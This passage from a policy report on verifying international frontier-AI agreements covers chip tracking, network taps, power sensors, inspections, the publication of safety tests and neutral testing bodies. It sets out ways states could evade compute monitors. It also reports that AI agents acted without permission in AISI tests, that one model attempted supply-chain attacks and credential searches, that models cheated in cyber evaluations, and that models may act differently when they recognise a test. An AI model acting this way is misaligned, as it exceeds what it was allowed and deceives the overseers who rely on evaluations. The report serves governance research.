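so they have about a 49% chance of finding at least one. If they make three rounds of visits and draw the sites afresh each time, the chance rises to 1 − 0.508³, or about 87%. To have a 95% chance in a single round, they would have to visit 63 sites.

If inspectors draw from all the declared sites in every round, any site they have visited could be inspected again. They could improve the result of three rounds to 94% by never visiting the same site twice, but the state would then know that it could safely break the rule at any site they had already seen.

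Visits may also miss a breach. If each visit to a site in breach reveals the violation only half the time, the chance of detecting a breach falls to 27% for one round of visits and 61% for three.

The calculation holds only if the forbidden work takes place at declared sites. If the state moves it to three data centres that are not on the list, inspectors cannot find it by visiting declared sites, even if they go to all 100 every week.

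Scher and Thiergart would track the chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. They think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that smaller ones would be too easy to hide among other computers. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres.

Counting chips also leaves a margin of error. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 million to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024. If inspectors lost track of 1%, 15,000 to 20,000 chips would be missing, enough to pass the 10^26 limit in roughly five to six months. Inspectors would also have to find the millions of chips that companies bought before tracking began.

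Inspectors have to work quickly as well as thoroughly. With one round a year, they would need three years to reach the 87% chance, and the forbidden model could be long finished by then. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI and finds that this problem gets worse over time. As computing power grows during the pause, a cheating state can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the time limit to month 31.8. The precise figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the direction is plausible. Baker and colleagues similarly doubt that verification could hold a fixed compute limit forever, and see verification as a way to gain time to build defences.

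### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and grouped the most promising verification methods into six layers. In principle, inspectors could use any one of these layers to answer all four questions. If they used several, a cheating state would have to defeat each of them. Many of the same methods recur in the eight proposed agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares.

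| Layer | What it records | Readiness | How a state might evade it | What could cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code, data and models that a chip uses | On sale, but probably not secure against a state | Exploit a flaw, or add one during manufacture | Separate devices, and staff who know about the tampering |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or out of a site | Designs and open research problems | Disguise the data, or use links without taps | Power sensors, because disguised work still uses electricity |
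| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Early experiments | Keep the forbidden work within the margin of error | Chip records and network taps, which are more precise |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Could start soon | Use a small, loyal and closely watched team | Technical layers, which do not depend on loyalty |
| Interviews | Contradictions in employees' accounts | Could start soon | Rehearse answers, or keep most staff ignorant | Intelligence and technical records |
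| National intelligence | Secret messages, informants' reports and signs of hidden sites | Already in use | Restrict communications and watch for spies | Tracking chips from the factory |

Chips could provide the most direct evidence. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. That software could issue an attestation of the code, model and data used in every job. But the state under inspection owns the chip and can take it apart. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reports that the makers of commercial AI chips do not try to protect them against physical attacks. Security researchers often find flaws even without such access. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies.

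Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist tampering by a well-funded state needs another 18 months to four years of development.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because governments can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. The best network taps would record the data passing between individual chips, but manufacturers often build those links into the same package as the chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping the connection between the data centre and the outside world instead. Their device would work in four steps:

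1. It rewrites the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as its exact timing, and calculates a hash of the contents.
2. It sends only the hash to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the operator check that nothing else leaves with it.
3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work to check the declaration.

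If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, a random check of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. This holds however much traffic the site handles. But if the operator has misreported only one in 10,000, the chance drops to 27%, so the method detects large violations more reliably than small ones.

The design needs no processor that both sides trust, which is valuable because neither side can easily rule out a flaw planted in a chip. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, but their paper specifies the device without testing a working one. The design also assumes that guards or cameras prevent any hidden connection. The device aims to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre over the tapped wires. It does not stop the work itself or address undeclared sites.

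Analog sensors give less detail. Inspectors would compare the electricity the chips used with the amount the declared work should have needed. They would also rerun randomly chosen parts of that work on a separate set of computers, to check that the operator had not invented it. A state could still hide a modest amount of extra computing within the measurement error.

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether outsiders can at least distinguish training a model from running one. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the verifier could observe only a signal leaking from the power supply. The researchers trained a classifier on 930 recordings. They then disguised training in four ways, such as slowing it down or mixing it with ordinary use of the model, and tested a version of the classifier on disguises it had not been trained on. This is the right kind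 of test because a state would invent its own disguises. But even with a perfect classifier, inspectors would learn only that training was taking place, not whether the model exceeded a limit.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) relies on readings from the chips. Its dataset covers 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, and 59 jobs of other kinds. The non-training jobs are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even a classifier that made no mistakes on them could have a false-alarm rate as high as 5% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 500 false alarms in 10,000 innocent jobs. The chips' owner might also falsify the readings, so this method needs either secure chips or a second source of evidence.

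The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. In a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly and report a false statement in confidence. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If 287 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people it would be 18%, and lower if fear for their families made them less likely to report.

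Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody wants to reveal one, because a large group has trouble keeping a false story consistent. Inspectors should keep to a narrow, agreed list of questions so that they do not learn trade secrets. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other state's permission, and international nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from them. But an agency may refuse to show its evidence for fear of exposing its source, and other states then have to decide whether to believe the agency.

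Some of the six layers share weaknesses. Network taps and analog sensors both depend on computers that the two sides trust to analyse the data. The layers that rely on people would all weaken together if AI took over more of the research and fewer employees knew what their company was doing. An agreement should therefore combine different kinds of layers, such as chip tracking, power sensors and whistleblowers.

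Compute limits also do not restrict research, even though better algorithms can make a permitted amount of computing more dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states might verify restrictions on such research. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both the computing and the people. If AI systems take over more of the research, the small number of experts will help inspectors less.

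### Physical access in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that states need not wait for secure chips if they are willing to let inspectors in. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count a random sample of the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any chips. This requires no new invention, but a state would have to accept a rival's representatives in some of its most sensitive buildings.

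Physical access could also help enforce a limit on training. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text sends out much less. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would have to check and monitor the cables, but would not need to see any code. However, researchers may find training methods that need less communication, so the speed limit on outside connections would need regular review.

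Governments may soon have a less intrusive way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond cannot be more than about 100 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another computer could then reply in its place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using such checks to enforce American export controls and suggests that experience with them could help with later international agreements. Export controls are a sensible place to try them, since a failure would do less harm there than under a treaty between rivals.

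### Chips that verify rules or enforce them

Some researchers propose adding a small secure processor to each AI chip and sealing both inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using such devices. In a verification-based agreement, the processor produces proof of what the chip has done, and governments decide how to respond to a breach. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processor blocks forbidden work, for example by preventing a large training run unless the model has passed certain safety checks. The rules could change only if all or most of the participating states approved the update with a cryptographic signature.

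The case for building enforcement into chips is that no state could abandon the agreement quickly. It would first have to make new chips without the enforcement device, which would give other states time to react. Governments might also not need to track and inspect chips as closely.

A processor that enforces an agreement automatically can block only what a program can recognise, and the danger often lies in what people do with the result of a calculation. A flaw could also be disastrous, because a state that learned to disable the enforcement device could free its own chips and then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving its rivals restricted. Governments should probably begin with verification and consider automatic enforcement only for a few simple rules, after years of attempts to break the devices.

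Either kind of agreement depends on devices that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. They also propose detailed checks on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 3,000 altered devices, the chance would be 95%. Sampling therefore protects well against plans that need thousands of chips, but offers almost no protection against the theft of a model, for which one altered device may be enough.

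In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version of this technology could be ready for mass production in one to two years. Newer estimates in *AI Security Priorities* suggest that in mid-2026, protection against the most capable states was still at least that far away.

### Three precedents from arms control

Rival states have shared verification equipment before. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from abroad. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Americans buried a cable close to the explosive and measured how quickly the shock wave crushed it, which indicated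 the size of the blast. The two sides signed new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December.

Two AI powers could copy this by each attaching its own sensors to one openly declared training run in the other's country. They would learn whether the sensors count operations correctly and whether the equipment reveals too much, without first agreeing to any limit. The comparison fails because the size of a training run is only a rough guide to what a model can do, whereas the size of an explosion is a fairly good measure of what the treaty restricted. The experiment also measured explosions that both sides had announced, so an AI version would not help find a hidden data centre.

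The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a more permanent monitoring system. It is designed to have 321 stations around the world, which measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive material in the air. They send their readings to a centre in Vienna, which shares them with member states. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The treaty has still not entered into force, so states can evidently run shared equipment for decades without a binding ban.

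No network could monitor AI from a distance the way seismic stations monitor nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion sends a signal through the earth that the testing state cannot switch off, but a data centre produces nothing comparable. Satellites may detect a data centre's heat or construction work, but not whether it is training a model or storing files. The most useful AI sensors would have to be inside the other state's buildings, and that state could remove them if relations broke down.

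The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides a model for the laboratories. Inspectors who take samples away for analysis send them to at least two laboratories approved by the treaty's organisation, the OPCW. To stay approved, a laboratory must keep passing proficiency tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds other useful parallels in the OPCW's inspections and in the treaty's controls on precursors (the ingredients of chemical weapons), which it compares with controls on AI chips.

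The proficiency tests would transfer well to AI, but the samples would not. A laboratory can analyse a few drops of a chemical without gaining a useful stock of it, but one that receives a model's weights has the entire model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a chemical's composition is the same whoever examines it.

### Washington and Beijing after Shenzhen

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has publicly accepted a limit that the other could verify. Besides the incident channel, their September 2026 summit produced a plan for a November dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Trump made clear at the time that he would not slow American development. He also claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead and said, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.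 That position would rule out most inspections and many joint tests.

The only reported limit from the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen is the one Bessent described, on keeping humans involved in major military actions. The Chinese account was less specific. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA pointed out that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

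Neither Rediff nor VOA mentions an exchange of testing methods, a session of the planned dialogue, or any limit on training, computing power or the release of models. Inspectors also could not check compliance with a spoken understanding about military decisions until the two governments defined a "major" action and said what a human must do before it. Even then, technical verification would be difficult. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could determine whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs.

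The United States and China could exchange testing practices more easily than they could agree on a limit, and the exchange would not commit either government to one. Their experts could compare how they count the operations in a training run and how they decide when a changed model needs a new test. They could do this without revealing a model or admitting an inspector. The two countries would need common methods for both tasks before they could verify any later limit.

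## Deciding what to publish

A safety test produces five kinds of information, and the institute that ran it must decide which of them to publish.

| Information | Who gains if the institute publishes it | Harm it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Method: tools, prompts, settings and grading rules | Other testers, who can repeat or criticise the test | The best ways of drawing out dangerous abilities also help attackers |
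| Test questions | Researchers checking that the questions are fair and correct | Developers may train on them, and some contain hazardous knowledge |
| Raw results: every answer and log | Analysts looking for errors, and engineers repairing the model | The log of a successful attack can serve as instructions |
| Conclusion | Customers, legislators and countries that cannot test | It may point attackers to a weakness, or mislead people if the test was poor |
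| Terms of access: version, safeguards, time, payment and any right to review the text | Anyone deciding how far to trust the rest | Little, apart from embarrassment and some commercial details |

A conclusion can mislead if outsiders cannot see the results behind it. OpenAI writes in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, gives the totals as 34 and 73 but adds that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for login credentials. A customer worried about stolen passwords could have been misled by the total.

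The terms of access are the easiest of the five to publish. In the Gemini enclave trial, the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues disclosed both facts, so readers know that the promise of secrecy depended partly on trusting Google.

### Why published questions stop working

If an institute publishes its questions, anyone can repeat the test and point out bad ones. But developers train models on text from the internet, so the questions and answers may end up in the training data. Suppose a model could solve half of a test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 30% of it. It will score about 65% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) instead of 50%. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that this inflation grows with the size of the model, so it may be worst for frontier models.

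Questions can also leak without anyone publishing them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran et al., 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In those studies, researchers had entered test questions into services that did not rule out training on users' conversations. Translating a test does not solve the problem, because a model that has seen the English original may recall the answers in another language.

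Secret questions stay useful for longer than published ones, but outsiders have to trust that the questions are fair and that the institute did not drop any after seeing awkward results. Institutes can reduce the need for trust on both points.

The institute publishes a few example questions, uses others regularly and keeps a reserve that no model has seen. MLCommons has such a reserve and took its questions for the Gemini trial from it. If a model does much better on the regular questions than on equally difficult reserve ones, it has probably seen the regular ones before. But once the institute sends a reserve question to a developer's server, it can no longer assume that the question is unseen. It can avoid this problem by using an enclave or running the model itself.

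This comparison works only if the two groups are equally difficult. CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on a public programming test but only 44% on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell about as much, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may simply be harder for models of that strength, and DeepSeek's drop doesn't show that it had trained on the public test.

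An institute with 600 questions could retire 200 a year, publish them so that outsiders can judge their quality, and write 200 new ones. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the institute needs a way to keep scores comparable. CAISI uses a method from school examinations that assumes a model's chance of solving a question depends on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. By estimating both from many models' results on many questions, an institute can compare models that took partly different tests. Leaked questions distort the estimates because they look easier than they are.

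**Cryptographic commitment.** An institute can also fix its questions in advance without revealing them:

1. Before the test, it adds a long random number to each question and its answer, and calculates a hash of the result.
2. It publishes the hashes with the date. Nobody can work out the questions from them, and the random numbers prevent anyone from testing a guess.
3. It runs the test.
4. When it retires the questions, it publishes them with their random numbers. Anyone can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that the institute changed nothing.

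Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box whose contents nobody can change. An auditor can pick some boxes at random and ask the institute to open them early. If 5% of a large set were faulty, an auditor who opened 100 boxes would have a 0.6% chance of finding no fault. Auditing a small test this way exposes a larger share of its questions. If eight of 150 questions were faulty, the auditor would have to read 46 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

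A dishonest institute could still show the auditor good questions and use different ones in the test. To prevent this, the auditor and the developer should both hold the same hashes of the questions, and an enclave can check the questions against those hashes before it runs the test.

A second institute could audit the test by reading all the questions in confidence, repeating part of the test and publishing a short opinion. It could judge whether the questions measure anything useful, which a hash cannot show. However, more people would see the secret questions, and a close ally may judge leniently. UK AISI and CAISI have published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but an auditor should not have helped design the test.

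Commitments cost almost nothing, so institutes should use them for every secret test. Audits are expensive, so priority should go to tests that might lead a government to restrict a model.

### What institutes publish now

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up from earlier frontier models in hacking ability. In May, AISI reported that it had since received a newer version, which did better and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Readers needed to know which version each report covered, because both versions had the same name.

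AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the July test in which agents acted without permission, including its disabled safeguards and open internet access. AISI also admits that it set up some tasks wrongly and had no dedicated real-time monitoring.

AISI published the number of runs for the two models involved, so readers can compare how often each acted without permission. Agents did so in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%. One of these was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and the other nine were among Mythos 5's 43, a rate of 21%. The overall rate therefore obscures a large difference between the models, although the runs were not fully independent because some agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

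In its public post, AISI does not name the other five models or give any model's score on the task itself. OpenAI's published account of Sol's part matches AISI's on the safeguards and internet access. AISI does not say whether either developer read a draft or could have blocked publication.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek gives the scores on nine tests, the main settings and the limits on how much text agents could use. CAISI chose the tests before it had the results, so it could not select them by score, a common form of distortion. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. If 27 equally good models averaged 60% on a test of 150 questions, the best score would typically be about 68% by chance alone.

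On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model appeared about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at eight months. It withheld the PortBench questions and promised a full description later. It also marked DeepSeek's score on one hacking test as an estimate from a subset of tasks, without saying how many. CAISI ran the model from its public weights, so DeepSeek could not have stopped the test by withdrawing access, but CAISI does not say whether the company saw the evaluation text before publication.

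The Network's guide gives more detail on what testers should record than on what they should publish. NAAIMES wants them to keep the logs of both the tested model and the model that graded it, and to label each run as a trial or a final test. They should also note any settings they tried and abandoned, whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them. The guide also advises testers to draft the report before the model arrives, as part of preregistration. But it sets no rule on who may read the logs or whether a developer may review the report. According to AISI, the Network's members agree that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.

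### The case for openness and the case for restraint

Publication lets people outside government check both developers and testers. After critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compiled the public evidence to check whether they were right. It could not have used results that institutes kept secret. AISI's published account of its own mistakes also helps other institutes avoid them.

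Countries without an institute have even more to gain. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that many societies use AI models but have little influence over the standards for them, and that tests developed in a few countries can miss how models perform elsewhere. It calls for common reporting standards and for institutes to exchange methods. A health ministry with no testers of its own could use a published method and a few sample questions to commission a test in its own language.

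The first reason to withhold information is that people could misuse it. In October 2026, UK AISI published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, describing a tool's method may help people misuse it nearly as much as releasing the software. Publishing which products a model can break into also risks helping attackers if the makers have not yet fixed them.

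Institutes also depend on developers' goodwill. AISI can switch off safeguards because developers treat it as a trusted partner, and a company that expects bad publicity may offer less access. There is little public evidence that this has happened. Anthropic did keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but its reported reason was unrelated to publicity. Still, the incentive could distort the public record, because institutes risk losing access when they criticise closed models but not open ones.

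Concerns about misuse and security apply mostly to test questions, logs and the most powerful methods. They rarely justify withholding a test's conclusion or the terms of access, so an institute should normally publish both. A fixed rule that every test leads to a public report would also protect the institute's relations with developers, since no company could complain of being singled out.

### Three reports on the same test

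One workable scheme is for the institute to write three reports, each for different readers. In the sample below, the invented model from the earlier cyber evaluation has also exploited an unpatched flaw in real software.

| | Public report | Regulator's report | Restricted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone | Authorities with power over the model, and its developer | Named staff at the institute, the developer, the cybersecurity agency and the software's maker |
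| Main result | The model completed 28 of 40 hacking tasks with safeguards off and six with them on | The result of each task and how it bears on the developer's legal duties | Full logs of the successful attacks |
| Unauthorised actions | The model scanned outside computers in two of 400 runs | Whether the developer's monitoring noticed | The addresses scanned and the commands used |
| Unrepaired flaw | The model exploited a flaw in widely used software; details will follow | The type of product, who uses it and when a repair is due | The product, the version and the working attack |
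| Method | Tools, time limits, number of attempts and one harmless sample task | The grading rules and most of the prompts | All prompts and questions |
| Access | Version, dates, safeguards removed, payments and who read the draft | The full agreement with the developer | Nothing further |

The public report can be less detailed than the others but must not be more reassuring. It should list what the institute left out and why, and include hashes of the other two reports so that nobody can change them without detection. The sharing tiers that governments have agreed on determine whether their institutes may read another country's restricted report.

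Developers and private testers already publish some findings in this way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model found several flaws in "a hardened operating system" and combined them to gain full control of it. This tells readers how capable the model is without revealing the attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the private testing company Irregular, groups its results by difficulty and reports that neither model it compared solved any task in the hardest group.

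The developer should get ten working days to suggest corrections and mark trade secrets. The institute would decide which changes to accept, and publish the developer's reply if the two still disagree.

The institute should publish its public report on the day the developer releases the model, or 30 days after testing ends if people are already using it, even if only inside the company. It may hold back a detail that would help attackers exploit an unrepaired flaw, but should publish the rest on time. Embarrassment to a company or a government should never justify a delay. The institute should publish the withheld detail after 90 days, a period many security researchers allow for repairs, unless an official independent of both the institute and the developer extends the delay once. It should privately warn those at risk immediately. AISI, for example, told the software platform GitHub about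 the agents' activity before publishing its incident report, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

Suppose one institute finds that a model completes 28 of 40 tasks and another finds 17. They should exchange logs and spend up to ten working days looking for the cause of the difference. They should first check that the successes were genuine, because UK AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If they still disagree, they should publish both results, the conditions of each test, and a joint statement of what they could not explain. The summary should lead with the higher number if the logs support it.

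Neither institute should be able to delay the report by continuing to argue, or to stop the other from publishing its own measurements. The right to publish matters because governments can silence their own testers, as US officials reportedly did with CAISI in June 2026. An institute that used the other's secret questions could still publish its score and the hashes without revealing the questions.

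## Choosing who runs the infrastructure and keeping it neutral

The right to publish gives an institute little independence if its funder can replace the director after an unwelcome report. Most proposals for international testing promise an independent or neutral body, but officials can check such a general promise only by looking at who controls the money, staff, site, models, reports and results.

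### Six questions to ask

If one contributor covers half the body's budget, it can retaliate against the body for a report it dislikes by withdrawing its funding. Officials can check whether the body could still finish the year's work without its largest contribution. A body that costs $40 million a year and accepts no more than a quarter of that from any contributor would need a $10 million reserve to survive a year without its largest one. Developers can contribute too, as long as a fixed formula sets the amount, so that no company can cut its payment after a bad result.

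A testing body's neutrality depends partly on who appoints its staff, who can dismiss its director and for what reasons, and, though this is easier to overlook, who grants security clearances. A state that decides who may see classified questions can exclude a tester without explaining why. Hungary wants the EU to have a team of independent evaluators with clearances granted in advance, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, a Romanian report based on documents seen by Politico. Such a team could start work quickly in an emergency, but whoever granted the clearances would control its membership. States under inspection may also reject individual inspectors. In 2023, Iran barred several experienced inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

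A host country's courts can order a laboratory to hand over its logs, and its ministers may be able to close it. International organisations usually sign a headquarters agreement, in which the host promises not to search their buildings or seize their records. But the agreement does not bind the countries where developers are based, so a treaty-protected laboratory in Geneva would still have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the American export order of June 2026.

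Officials should count every company and government that could stop a test on its own by cutting off the models or the computing power. A laboratory that rents American cloud computers and reaches a model through its American developer's servers depends on the cloud company, the developer and the US government. Buying its own computers would end only its dependence on the cloud company.

The voting rules usually show who can block a report. If a board must approve each report unanimously, every member has a veto. Allowing the director to publish after a fixed period for comments removes that veto.

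The founding agreement should settle who may use the results, including whether non-members receive warnings and whether a regulator may rely on a result in court. It should also set rules for using the attack methods that testers discover. Otherwise a state might join a shared hacking laboratory mainly to collect those methods for its intelligence service.

A body can do well on all six questions and still favour one side, for example because most of its staff used to work for the same developer. Its record is better evidence of neutrality, so officials should ask whether it has ever published a finding that hurt its host or its largest contributor. A new body has no record, so its founders could commission an outside review after two or three years.

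The table applies the questions to five arrangements. Two of them, a UN institution and an authority that three companies are planning, do not exist yet, so the answers for them are only the likely ones.

| | Network of national institutes | UN institution | Body led by one state or allies | Companies' authority | Regulators with their own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each government | Member states | Mainly the leader | Member companies | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |
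| Who appoints staff | Each government | Member states jointly | The leader, in practice | A board the companies choose | The state |
| Whose law governs the site | Each host's | The host's, limited by a headquarters agreement | Usually the leader's | Probably American | The regulator's own |
| Who can cut off models | Developers and their home governments | Developers and their home governments | The leader, if the developers are its own | Each company, for its own models | Developers, who may face a penalty |
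| Who can block a report | Each government, for its own institute | It depends on the voting rules | The leader | The companies, unless the charter prevents it | The regulator |
| Who may use the results | Members, under their agreements | All members | The leader and its chosen partners | Whoever the companies choose | The regulator, and others if secrecy law allows |

### Leaving the work with national institutes

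National institutes already have staff, tools and some experience of working together, so governments could strengthen the institutes' network without negotiating a treaty. For example, the Atlantic Council proposes that institutes exchange methods under common reporting standards. This would spread testing among many countries instead of concentrating it in one organisation.

Spreading the work also makes findings harder to suppress. Suppose three institutes each hold the logs of a test that embarrasses a powerful company, and each government has a 30% chance of silencing its own institute. If the governments decide independently, the finding stays secret only if all three suppress it, a 2.7% chance (0.3³). If they ran one laboratory together and had to agree on every report, any of them could block the finding, and the chance of secrecy would be about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The advantage shrinks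 if one ally can put pressure on all three governments.

The main objection is that a network spreads testing across institutes, but access to the models still depends on their developers. In September 2026, the US government could ask American developers to withhold their models, so it did not need to persuade any foreign institute to stop testing.

A network also has no authority over its members. Each institute works for its own government, so a country outside the network has no right to any institute's help. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says that it wants to help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". This probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but somebody else has to act when they refuse. In *Guardrails for growth*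 (2026), a House of Commons committee listed the lack of a legal power to obtain models among the gaps in British regulation.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The leading proposal for a UN institution came from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. On 21 September 2026 they launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement of less than a page. It asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

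The statement's most ambitious request is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out. It also directs its demand for mandatory testing at companies, which leaves open whose law would require the tests.

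Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries, which may reflect a new signature or a double count of Finland. Nine more countries soon joined, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at launch, and the United States and China still had not signed by late October.

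Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Their tasks would be similar. The IAEA sets safety standards, inspects nuclear material and helps poorer countries use nuclear technology, and the Finnish-Norwegian statement also combines oversight with wider access to AI's benefits. But the United States and the Soviet Union both helped to found the IAEA in 1957, whereas neither of today's leading AI powers supports the new proposal. Model weights are also harder to control than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because a thief could carry them away on a few storage drives.

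The best argument for a UN institution is that it could serve everyone a model might harm, including countries that no alliance would invite. Its member states would share the costs, and a headquarters agreement would give it some protection from its host country. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the initiative.

But wide membership could make it easier to block reports. If 31 governments had to approve each report unanimously, and each had an independent 5% chance of objecting, at least one would object about 80% of the time (1 − 0.95³¹). Any UN institution should therefore let its director publish technical findings without a vote. Members could keep the right to decide what to do about them.

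AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to prioritising a new institution. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on as before, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch. He thinks politicians have lost control of the companies, not of the technology. In his view, the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable by enforcing European law and laws against hacking. He said the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

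Spielkamp is right that governments need not wait for UN members to agree on a statute. The Commission can already fine developers under the AI Act, and it could begin an investigation long before then. His point about hacking laws is less certain, because those laws usually require a person to have gained access intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. After the breach of its Medicare portal, Australia accepted a recommendation to consider changing its criminal law for serious misconduct, which suggests that its existing law may have gaps. Enforcement in Brussels or Washington also would not give a country such as Kenya the right to receive warnings or evidence. Governments can enforce existing law while they negotiate, but a ministry with only a few AI specialists should probably assign them to enforcement first.

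The October follow-up was modest. Leaders from 31 countries met online, and experts from interested states will discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot programme, modelled on aviation, for sharing reports of serious failures and near misses. This would be a sensible start because it needs no treaty, and governments would find out whether they trust one another with sensitive reports before they built anything larger. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has been discussing an "international technology stability council", according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026).

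### An organisation led by one country

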